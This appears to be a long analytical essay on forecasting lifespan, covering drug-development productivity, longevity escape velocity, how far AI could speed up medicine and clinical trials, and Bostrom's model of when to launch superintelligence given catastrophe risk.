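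The decline in new drugs per dollar seems to have stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, found a modest rise after that, and linked it to better evidence about which targets matter and to more work on rare diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024.

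But companies were also spending much more. Deloitte's annual survey of large drug companies put the average cost of bringing a drug to market at about $1.2 billion in 2010 and $2.2 billion in 2024, an increase of roughly 30 per cent after inflation. Large companies may do worse than the industry as a whole, since many new drugs start in small firms. Together, the figures suggest that the long fall has ended, but they don't show a strong recovery.

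Death rates kept falling throughout the 80-fold decline, partly because companies and governments spent far more on research and partly for reasons other than new drugs, such as less smoking. Life expectancy can therefore rise steadily even as progress becomes more expensive. The trend may continue only if spending keeps growing or research becomes more productive.

### How far away is escape velocity?

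Longevity escape velocity requires medicine to add a full year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. If medicine adds 0.2 years per calendar year, it would have to progress five times as fast to reach that rate.

Take a 40-year-old who has 40 years left at today's death rates. Each year uses up one year and medicine gives back 0.2, so the total shrinks by 0.8 a year and lasts 40/0.8, or 50 years. This person lives to 90 instead of 80. The same calculation for other rates gives:

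| Years added per calendar year | Years left at 40 | Age at death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 43 | 83 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 440 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

(The table assumes that everyone lives for exactly the expected time. In reality, each birthday costs slightly less than a year, because a person who reaches it has survived the risks of the year before.)

Most of the benefit comes close to the threshold. Raising the rate from 0.07 to 0.5, a sevenfold increase, adds 37 years, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 320. The lowest rate in the table is the most realistic for now. The Congressional Budget Office projects that life expectancy at 65 will rise from 19.8 further years to 21.9 over three decades, which is 0.07 a year. Medicine would have to add years about 14 times as fast to reach escape velocity.

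Life expectancy at birth can be a misleading measure of progress against ageing. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* reports that it rose by an average of 0.29 years per calendar year over two decades, and by 1.1 in Rwanda. Rwanda's rise reflected far fewer deaths among children and young adults, not an escape from ageing.

In *Escape Velocity*, the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) described the threshold in terms of death rates. He reasoned that because the risk of dying rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age, a person's risk would stop rising if medicine cut death rates at every age by about 10 per cent a year. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at 0.2 per cent, which is plausible at 40, would live another 500 years on average. If death rates fall by 1.1 per cent a year, as the ONS assumes, a person's risk still rises by nearly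 9 per cent a year.

De Grey argues that this is achievable because early therapies could keep people alive until better ones arrive. If the first therapies that repair the damage of ageing extended healthy life by 30 per cent, their users would have about 20 more years to wait. The argument holds only if the second generation of therapies arrives within that time and repairs whatever the first one missed.

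### De Grey's and Kurzweil's dates

De Grey and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have both put dates on their predictions, but they expect the gains to come from different technologies.

| Prediction | Due | What it relies on | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey (2004): treble the remaining life of middle-aged mice | 2014, with enough funding | Ordinary biomedical research | Not achieved |
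| De Grey (2004): effective rejuvenation therapies for people | 2029 at the earliest, possibly 2104 | Ordinary biomedical research | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil (1999): life expectancy above 100 | 2019 | Biotechnology and ever faster computers | About 79 in the US, 84 in Japan |
| Kurzweil (2003): nanotechnology helps people overcome disease and live longer | 2020s | Molecular nanotechnology | No such machines in medicine |
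| Kurzweil (2024): escape velocity for the most diligent people | About 2030 | AI-driven biotechnology, then nanorobots | Not yet due |

De Grey's mouse prediction assumed perhaps $100 million a year in funding, and his own foundation had only a small fraction of that. The prediction's failure therefore doesn't show that the science was wrong, but results in mice are still far from the target of trebling remaining life, which would be an increase of 200 per cent. David Harrison and colleagues (2009) gave the drug rapamycin to mice aged about 20 months and extended remaining life by 28 per cent in males and 38 per cent in females. In 2024, a gene therapy roughly doubled the remaining life of much older mice, but they would have lived only about nine more weeks without it.

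In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil overestimated life expectancy in 2019 by at least 15 years. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to speed up biotechnology in the 2020s and medical nanorobots to follow in the 2030s, about a decade later than he had hoped in 2003.

Medical nanorobots are proposed machines, smaller than a cell, that would travel through the body and repair it. Robert Freitas published one of the most detailed designs in 1998. His "respirocyte" is an artificial red blood cell, a diamond-like sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across that stores oxygen under high pressure. By his calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. It would contain about 18 billion precisely placed atoms, compared with 18 in the carbon X that Cowie and colleagues made in 2026.

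Laboratories have made simpler devices that people also call nanorobots. In 2018, Suping Li and colleagues folded DNA into tubes that opened in the blood vessels of tumours in mice and released an enzyme that blocked the vessels with clots. The tubes can deliver a drug, but they can't inspect and repair a cell.

Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on several of the same premises as a hard takeoff, including fast AI progress and molecular nanotechnology. The forecast in de Grey's 2004 paper depends on neither. It assumes researchers can repair ageing with the kinds of therapy that already exist or are being developed, and it could prove right or wrong whatever happens in AI.

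### What the steady forecast takes for granted

The steady forecast assumes that future breakthroughs will be about as frequent and as useful as past ones, such as antibiotics and heart drugs, which helped to produce the trend that demographers extend. It does not allow for a new kind of treatment, such as one that slowed ageing itself, which would break the trend. The Congressional Budget Office acknowledges this possibility in general terms when it lists advances in medical technology among the reasons its projections are uncertain.

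The steady-progress forecast also assumes that gains will be spread over many diseases. Olshansky and colleagues calculated in 1990 that eliminating every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy at birth. Someone who survives cancer at 75 still faces heart disease, stroke and dementia, and the risk of each rises quickly with age. Even a spectacular success against one disease would therefore raise life expectancy only about as much as an ordinary decade or two of progress. Raising it far above the trend would require progress against most major diseases at once, or against the ageing that makes them all more likely.

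The remaining assumption is that trials will take about as long as they do now. The forecast builds this in because it relies on past death rates from a period when new drugs took a decade or more to test, even though no mortality model includes trial length. AI could change how long testing takes without a takeoff if it helped companies choose better drugs or run shorter trials.

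## How much AI can speed up medicine short of a takeoff

AI could make medical research several times faster without a hard takeoff. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. He predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in the 5 to 10 years after what he calls "powerful AI" arrives.

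### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for weeks, order materials and direct laboratory experiments, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei rejects two extreme forecasts about such a system. The first is that AI would solve every problem almost at once and transform the world within seconds or days. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however clever the AI is. The second is that missing data and social obstacles would hold progress back so much that superhuman intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster, especially if they could run experiments as well as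 analyse results.

For each field, he asks how much greater intelligence would help, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive guide to the essay, lists the five limits he gives:

- Experiments take time, since cells have to grow and animals have to age.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, even with vastly more computing power.
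- People impose limits through laws, ethics and a reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For instance, an AI might invent a test on cells that gives the same information as a test on live animals.

His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them at the same time. Some could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit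 genes.

CRISPR also shows the limits of his argument. Researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. Smarter scientists might have avoided much of the 25-year delay before 2012, but development and trials took up most of the next 11 years.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same average speed as a hundred in one, so his doubt is about how short a year is. Some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a minimum time, so only a few rounds fit in a single year.

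His most radical prediction is that the human lifespan will double to about 150. He argues that because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, another century's worth of progress might double it again. This argument is weak because much of the earlier rise came from saving infants and children, which rich countries can't repeat on that scale. He also cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. In a footnote, he concedes that even if AI did double the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it yet.

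Some readers thought Amodei's essay too cautious. One commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that he seems to assume AI will stop improving slightly above the level of the best humans. But in his footnote on self-improvement, Amodei writes that he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks experiments and other limits will matter more to the pace of science. He can therefore accept premises 1 to 3 of the fast scenario and still reject the fastest version of premise 4, the quick step from thinking to physical technology. Another commenter asked how he could be confident that far greater intelligence would find no way around those limits.

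In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines it arriving in about 2027. He also stressed in 2024 that very effective drugs already get through trials quickly, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he worries more about institutions that can't keep up. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants faster approval for AI-discovered drugs. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he wants regulators to set standards now for accepting simulations, validated biomarkers and synthetic control arms, which replace some or all of a trial's placebo group with existing or simulated data. He has also admitted that AI companies, including his own, have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the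 world.

### Missing data and slow feedback

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that even a superintelligence couldn't cure ageing within a few years. In *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* (2026), he gives two reasons. The first is that the training data doesn't exist. Companies trained language and image models on billions of real examples from the internet, but there is nothing comparable for the chemistry of human bodies at different ages and with different illnesses, and privacy laws would make such data very hard to collect. The second is that feedback would be slow. A person can judge a picture in seconds, but the effects and side effects of an anti-ageing drug may take decades to appear.

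The data problem is serious, although AI doesn't always need billions of examples. AlphaFold needed little more than 100,000 protein structures. But Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that proteins were an unusually convenient case, because the data was clean and standardised and biologists already knew how to check the answers. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and no similar database exists for it. A biopsy shows a few of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is in a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells become resistant to a drug.

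In answer, Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that analyses old data, designs new experiments and has robots or people carry them out. This would produce the missing data, but only as fast as the experiments run. Niko McCarty, replying to Amodei in *Levers for Biological Progress*, writes that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells typically takes up to a week, and that human cells divide about once a day. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it.

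Laboratories could avoid some of this waiting by using faster-growing bacteria. The gut bacterium that most of them use to copy DNA divides every 20 minutes at best, while a species from a salt marsh divides every 9.4 minutes. Other delays are harder to foresee. McCarty quotes the head of a laboratory that spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

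Miller's feedback problem depends on what the treatment does. Suppose 70-year-olds have a 2 per cent chance of dying within a year. A therapy that restored them to the health of 63-year-olds would roughly halve that risk, and a one-year trial with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A drug that halved their rate of ageing would lower their risk by about 5 per cent after a year and by nearly 40 per cent after ten. Detecting the first-year reduction would take about 300,000 people in each group, so in practice researchers would have to wait for the effect to grow.

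It could therefore take much less time than Miller suggests to show that rejuvenation reduces deaths, but harms that take 20 years to appear would still take that long to detect.

A reader of Miller's post suggested that a superintelligence could plausibly find a cure fast by avoiding most of the waiting. It could run trillions of tiny experiments on tissue, study zebrafish that develop cancer within weeks, and perhaps simulate a human body from its atoms up. Miller replied that biology has no known first principles from which to simulate a body, and that the first several thousand patients to receive cancer-killing nanorobots would probably die in gruesome ways. Short-lived animals and tissue samples would speed up the search for treatments, but they can't replace the final test in people, because many treatments that work in them fail in people.

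### Long delays and even larger gains

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the optimistic case in *The costs of caution* (2023), though she still argued for developing AI more slowly because a catastrophe might be irreversible. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and Piper expects AI to supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of better ones. She argues that someone who thinks people could cure cancer by 2200 should think AI has a good chance of curing it within years.

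One reader objected that more researchers wouldn't help much beyond a certain point. The Covid vaccines, for example, took almost no time to design compared with testing, making and distributing them. Another replied that AI could still bring a cure forward by more than a century, even with years of delay. If AI matches human researchers in 2035 and a cure then needs five years of trials and manufacturing, it arrives in 2040 instead of 2200.

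The reply is correct, but it assumes that researchers get the cure right on nearly the first attempt. If each attempt depends on what they learned about patients from the last one, the delays add up. Amodei expects about a year per drug and "a few tries", so three attempts would take about three years. At six years each, three attempts would take 18 years and ten would take 60. With ten attempts, the cure would arrive in 2095, when someone who is 40 today would be 109, though that is still more than a century before Piper's date of 2200.

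### From target to patient

How long each attempt takes depends on the stages of drug development, and AI can shorten some of these far more than others.

Drug development starts with choosing a target, and regulators play almost no part at this stage. AI can search genetic data and published research for candidate targets in days. Testing one in cells takes weeks or months, and only a trial in patients can confirm that blocking it helps.

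The next step is to find a molecule that acts on the target and is safe enough to test. AI has saved the most time at this step so far, because software can propose and rank molecules before chemists make any. Chemists still have to make the highest-ranked ones and test them in cells and animals, and the results guide the next set of designs.

Animal safety tests have a minimum length. A drug that people will take for years normally needs about six months of tests in rodents and up to nine months in a second species. AI could predict which molecules will fail so that developers don't test them, but regulators decide whether a prediction can replace a test. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs and replace it with methods such as computer models and lab-grown human tissue.

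Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people. Doctors raise the dose in steps and watch for reactions for days or weeks at each step. The average phase 1 trial lasts more than two years, so much of that time must go to recruitment, preparation and paperwork, which AI can help with.

Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, has to last as long as the disease takes to respond, which may be a few weeks for an infection and more than a year for Alzheimer's. AI could pick patients who are likely to benefit and suggest better measurements, but researchers would still have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

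Phase 3 trials are large because most drugs help only a little. Amodei argues that more effective drugs would need much smaller trials, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose 40 per cent of untreated patients die within a year. If a drug reduces that to 35 per cent, a trial needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug reduces it to 10 per cent, about 30 in each group are enough, and recruiting 60 patients is much quicker than recruiting 3,000.

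Both trials, however, have to follow their patients for a year. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes this point against Amodei in Transformer's article. A trial that measures whether patients remain free of cancer for five years takes at least five years, however good the drug is. Doctors could avoid some of the wait with a biomarker, such as a blood test that predicts survival. AI could help find one, but showing that it predicts survival requires data from trials that followed patients for the full period. Biomarkers could therefore make later trials much faster than the first ones.

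The speed of regulatory review depends almost entirely on rules and staff, since reviewers don't have to wait for patients to respond to a drug. AI can prepare an application and help officials check it. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher program that aims to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. Even if every drug were reviewed that quickly, it would save less than a year per drug.

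Roll-out requires factories, trained staff and funding. Amodei notes that people generally get to use medicines once they are approved, which is not true of every technology. The Covid vaccines show how fast all the stages can go in an emergency. They won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But governments paid for factories before they knew the vaccines worked, infections were so common that trials produced results quickly, and researchers had studied related viruses for years.

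### Why success matters more than speed

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test and review. If AI made discovery instant, development would take six years instead of ten, which is about 1.7 times as fast. Also cutting testing and review to three years would make it about 3.3 times as fast. Even people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful accept this kind of arithmetic. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies it to a shopping trip, in which a faster car can't shorten the time spent choosing groceries.

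Faster discovery makes each drug available sooner, but doesn't by itself increase the number that pass their trials each year. About 8 per cent of the drugs that enter trials are approved. Phase 2 eliminates more of them than any other phase, and 29 per cent of the drugs that reach it pass. If better drug targets doubled that rate to 58 per cent and nothing else changed, about 16 per cent of the drugs that enter trials would be approved.

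The table assumes that researchers begin enough projects each year to send 100 drugs into trials. It counts approvals only from projects that start from now on.

| | Approvals within 8 years | Within 14 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0 | 32 | 80 | 240 |
| Instant discovery | 16 | 64 | 112 | 272 |
| Twice the success rate | 0 | 64 | 160 | 480 |
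| Both | 32 | 128 | 224 | 544 |

Instant discovery is better for somebody who needs a new drug soon, but after 14 years the higher success rate produces more drugs, and the gap keeps growing. Faster discovery could also send more drugs into trials, but twice as many drugs would need about twice as many volunteers, doctors and trial sites.

Some evidence suggests that better information raises the success rate. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. There is less evidence that AI raises the rate. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the trials of AI-discovered drugs that had finished by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate, but in phase 2 only 4 of 10 did. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could be from about 12 to 74 per cent. These results suggest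 that AI was already good at designing safe molecules, but they don't yet show that it chooses better targets.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

The most important controlled trial so far tested rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. AI identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. *AI Meets IPF*, by the company's researchers, compares this with an industry average of two and a half to four years. If every later stage took the usual time, saving one to two and a half years would cut the time from target to market from 13.5 years to between 11 and 12.5.

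After a first trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a 12-week phase 2a trial with 71 patients in China. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that 54 patients received one of three doses and 17 received a placebo. Researchers measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. The average rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

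That is encouraging because the disease normally makes this figure fall, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug works. The 95 per cent interval was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the high-dose group and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres between the groups, with a range from about −11 to 248, so chance could explain it.

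The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, found that 72 to 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on the placebo. Drug Discovery and Development reports that seven patients stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking an existing drug for the disease. Only 12 of the 18 on the highest dose completed the treatment.

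The next trials are meant to be more informative. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) lists a second phase 2a trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States. *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, in Drug Discovery News, reports that Insilico also planned a phase 3 trial.

Another company's experience shows why longer trials matter. Recursion used AI to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. In a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, brain scans after a year looked promising at the higher dose. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the improvement, and in May 2025 the company dropped the drug.

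How far AI-discovered drugs have progressed depends on the definition. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has reached the end of phase 3, and its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in two trials. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations of molecules and used some machine learning, but people had already identified the target. By a stricter definition, in which AI finds both the target and the molecule, rentosertib's phase 2a trial was the first of its kind. Transformer found no drug on the market in 2026 that anyone had labelled as AI-discovered.

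AI's role in more basic discoveries can be hard to establish. Suppose a company announces that its AI helped discover a new enzyme, and a laboratory then says it had already studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the AI. If the laboratory is right, the AI might still have contributed something new, but the case would be poor evidence that AI can make such discoveries by itself. It would also be little help in predicting how soon patients would benefit, since even a tool as useful as CRISPR took 11 years to lead to an approved medicine.

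## Whether to forecast takeoff and medicine separately

A forecaster who wants one figure for how long people will live could take the steady trend in death rates and make it a little steeper to allow for AI. Or they could forecast medicine assuming no takeoff, forecast the takeoff and its effects separately, and combine the two only when a decision requires it.

### What the two forecasts share

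The case for separating them is stronger for some premises of the fast scenario than for others.

| Premise | Main evidence | Bearing on medicine without a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do AI research | Tests of AI agents, records inside AI companies | Slight |
| 2. The returns are high enough | Growth in software efficiency compared with research effort | None |
| 3. Compute doesn't hold the loop back | Chip prices, wages, experiments at different scales | Slight |
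| 4. Thinking quickly becomes physical technology | Length of experiments, trials and construction | Large |
| 5. A fast way to build things exists | Robots, living cells, mechanosynthesis | Small, since making a drug is rarely the slowest step |
| 6. Much technology is undiscovered and within reach | Physical limits, examples in nature | Large |

If researchers measured the returns parameter and got 2 instead of 0.7, a hard takeoff would look much more likely, but demographers would have no reason to change their forecast for a world without one. We also can't learn anything about the returns to AI research from two centuries of death rates. The two kinds of research have different limiting steps as well, since AI research may have to wait for chips, while drug research has to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

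The two forecasts can be made separately, but they are not independent, because premises 4 and 6 matter to both. A blood test that reliably predicted survival would shorten trials with or without a takeoff, and if nothing can slow ageing, both forecasts of lifespan should come down.

The two forecasts also differ in how their possible outcomes are spread. The Office for National Statistics' high and low projections of life expectancy for girls born in 2024 are only seven years apart, and most outcomes lie near the middle. A takeoff could lead to an early death or a life of centuries, with outcomes in between much less likely.

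AI researchers give much later dates for AI's effects than for its abilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Wording probably explains some of the 69-year gap, since different framings of the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

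Combining takeoff and medical progress in a single trend makes it easy to count the takeoff twice or leave it out. Suppose a forecaster raises the yearly improvement in death rates from 1.1 to 1.5 per cent because a takeoff might happen. Adding a separate takeoff scenario with a 10 per cent chance then counts the takeoff twice. Another forecaster might keep the 1.1 per cent on the grounds that past trends already include the effects of new technology, but this leaves the takeoff out, because no past year had one.

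### Conditional forecasts and mixtures

A conditional forecast assumes that some event does or does not happen. A mixture combines several conditional forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its condition.

Suppose a 40-year-old has 45 more years under steady progress, 200 after a good takeoff and 10 after a catastrophic one. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is

0.8 × 45 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.1 × 10 = 57 years

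That means death at 97, but in the three scenarios this person dies at 85, 240 or 50. The average is correct, though it doesn't describe any future the forecaster expects.

It also responds oddly to new information:

| Change to the example | Average years left | Median years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 45 |
| Ordinary medicine adds 5 years to the steady forecast | 61 | 50 |
| Good takeoff has a probability of 0.2, steady progress 0.7 | 72.5 | 45 |
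| Catastrophe has a probability of 0.2, steady progress 0.7 | 53.5 | 45 |
| A good takeoff brings 1,400 more years | 177 | 45 |

Doubling the chance of dying at 50 lowers the average by only 3.5 years, while assuming a longer life after a good takeoff, which nobody can measure, raises it by 120 years. The median changes much less, but it doesn't show either kind of takeoff. The three scenarios and their probabilities are more useful for making decisions than the average or the median.

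In a 2023 online discussion, a doctor in India estimated about a 70 per cent chance of longevity escape velocity within 20 years, assuming no superhuman AI or other global catastrophe came first. The doctor's reasons included replacement organs, better cancer treatments and obesity drugs, though the doctor expected the brain to be the hardest organ to repair.

The doctor described the 70 per cent estimate as an overall impression of a broad field. It is very optimistic, since the Congressional Budget Office's projections imply that life expectancy at 65 will rise at about a fourteenth of the required rate. The estimate is also conditional, which is easy to overlook. The doctor thought some form of human-level AI was very likely by 2043, so the 70 per cent was not the chance that ordinary medicine would reach that rate first.

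The doctor, who was under 30, also estimated an 80 per cent chance of living to see escape velocity if AI stopped at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4, so that forecast can no longer be checked. This is a drawback of conditional forecasts, which can be checked only if their conditions come true.

### Bostrom's comparison of life with and without superintelligence

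*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares two conditional forecasts. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. It also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine cuts everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that if it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

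Launching superintelligence immediately then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. The two sides are equal at a risk of about 97 per cent. If a good outcome added only 20 years, they would be equal at 33 per cent.

Bostrom next allows for a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk but people keep dying of other causes. If the launch comes after t years, expected remaining life is

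(1 − e^(−mt)) / m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P) / n

Here m is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), n is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and P is the risk of catastrophe at launch. The first term is the number of years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

If s is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to

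(m − n) / (m + s)

When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, s is 0.105 and the best P is about 19 per cent, whatever the risk was at the start. Below that level, another year's wait costs more in ordinary deaths than it saves in AI risk. These are the best waiting times:

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
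| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model for the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the mistake, and his formula gives the reader's figure.)

A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest after developers have a system capable enough to study but before they deploy it widely. In many cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly, then pause for some months or a few years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't treat it as a policy recommendation, because a badly run pause could make things worse.

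The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom also tests, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 are worth about 18. The break-even risk then falls to about 44 per cent. If life after a good launch is also twice as pleasant, it rises to about 72 per cent.

The harm from delaying superintelligence also depends on medical progress. Bostrom expects AI that falls short of superintelligence to reduce deaths only slowly, since new treatments need long trials and then must reach patients. But he accepts that an effective anti-ageing therapy would make waiting much less harmful. If people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of just under ten years does now.

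He doesn't estimate how likely such a therapy is, an omission one reader objected to. That likelihood matters a great deal on the doctor's figures. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence, and otherwise 40, has an expectancy of about 1,130 years, so the break-even risk is only 19 per cent. The doctor opposed speeding up AI and put its risk at about 30 per cent, which is above that break-even point.

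### Objections to Bostrom's model

The constant death rate is a serious weakness. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but puts too many of the deaths in the near future, which exaggerates the harm of waiting. At 2.5 per cent a year, 22 per cent of people would die during a ten-year wait. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or under 0.8 per cent of the world's population.

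If the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the same formula with realistic death rates gives a wait of about ten years instead of eight months. For a 40-year-old, who is unlikely to die soon, it gives about 15 years. Bostrom recognises that the best launch date is earlier for the old and the sick than for the young, but his main tables use one death rate for everyone.

Another objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations and the wishes of living people who care about them. Bostrom made the restriction openly and left the interests of future generations for later work, but even a small allowance for them has a large effect. The reader who rebuilt the model supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. The eight-month wait then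 became 11 years, and people still expected to live for about 1,000 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch to about 6 per cent, from 19.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that people can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a government couldn't use the calculation to justify a launch that most people opposed.

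Other readers questioned who would receive the treatments. If only billionaires got them, average life expectancy would hardly change. One reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone counts the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people. Bostrom replied that the break-even figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. At a 90 per cent risk, for example, life expectancy is 140 years, but nine times out of ten everyone dies immediately.

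### Extrapolating from the past or reasoning from causes

Separate forecasts also allow different methods. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in general about whether to extrapolate from past cases or reason about causes.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky drew on the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern depended on people's expectations. Once workers and companies expected high inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. A pattern in past data can therefore fail when its causes change. Yudkowsky applied this to economic growth, because human brains stayed much the same throughout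 the period the growth statistics cover.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson replied with a post called *Test Near, Apply Far*. He argued that inventing new theories and abstractions is far too easy, so people should first test them on nearby cases, where there is plenty of evidence, and use only those that work there to think about the distant future.

Each argument exposes a weakness in the other. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect an old pattern to break, but not a way to predict what will replace it. Hanson's rule guards against attractive but untested theories, but a theory can pass every nearby test and still fail once conditions change. Extrapolation also doesn't always lead to a forecast of steady progress, as Hanson's own growth forecast shows.

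Hanson's approach suits forecasts of medicine without a takeoff, because they assume that the causes of falling death rates stay roughly the same, and because Andrade and colleagues could test forecasting methods on generations whose lifespans were already known. A takeoff would change those causes, so forecasting one requires reasoning of Yudkowsky's kind. Parts of that reasoning can still pass Hanson's test, since researchers can already measure how much running more experiments speeds up AI research, or how long a new laboratory takes to build.

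### Is the dividing line arbitrary?

Takeoff speeds form a continuum, so any line between "takeoff" and "steady progress" is partly arbitrary. For example, Amodei's forecast of up to a century of medical progress in a decade fits neither category well.

Moving a borderline future from one category to the other changes the probability and average of each category but not the overall average, so an arbitrary line between them doesn't make the mixture wrong. The line causes problems when people compare forecasts that use different lines, or when a category contains futures that call for different decisions.

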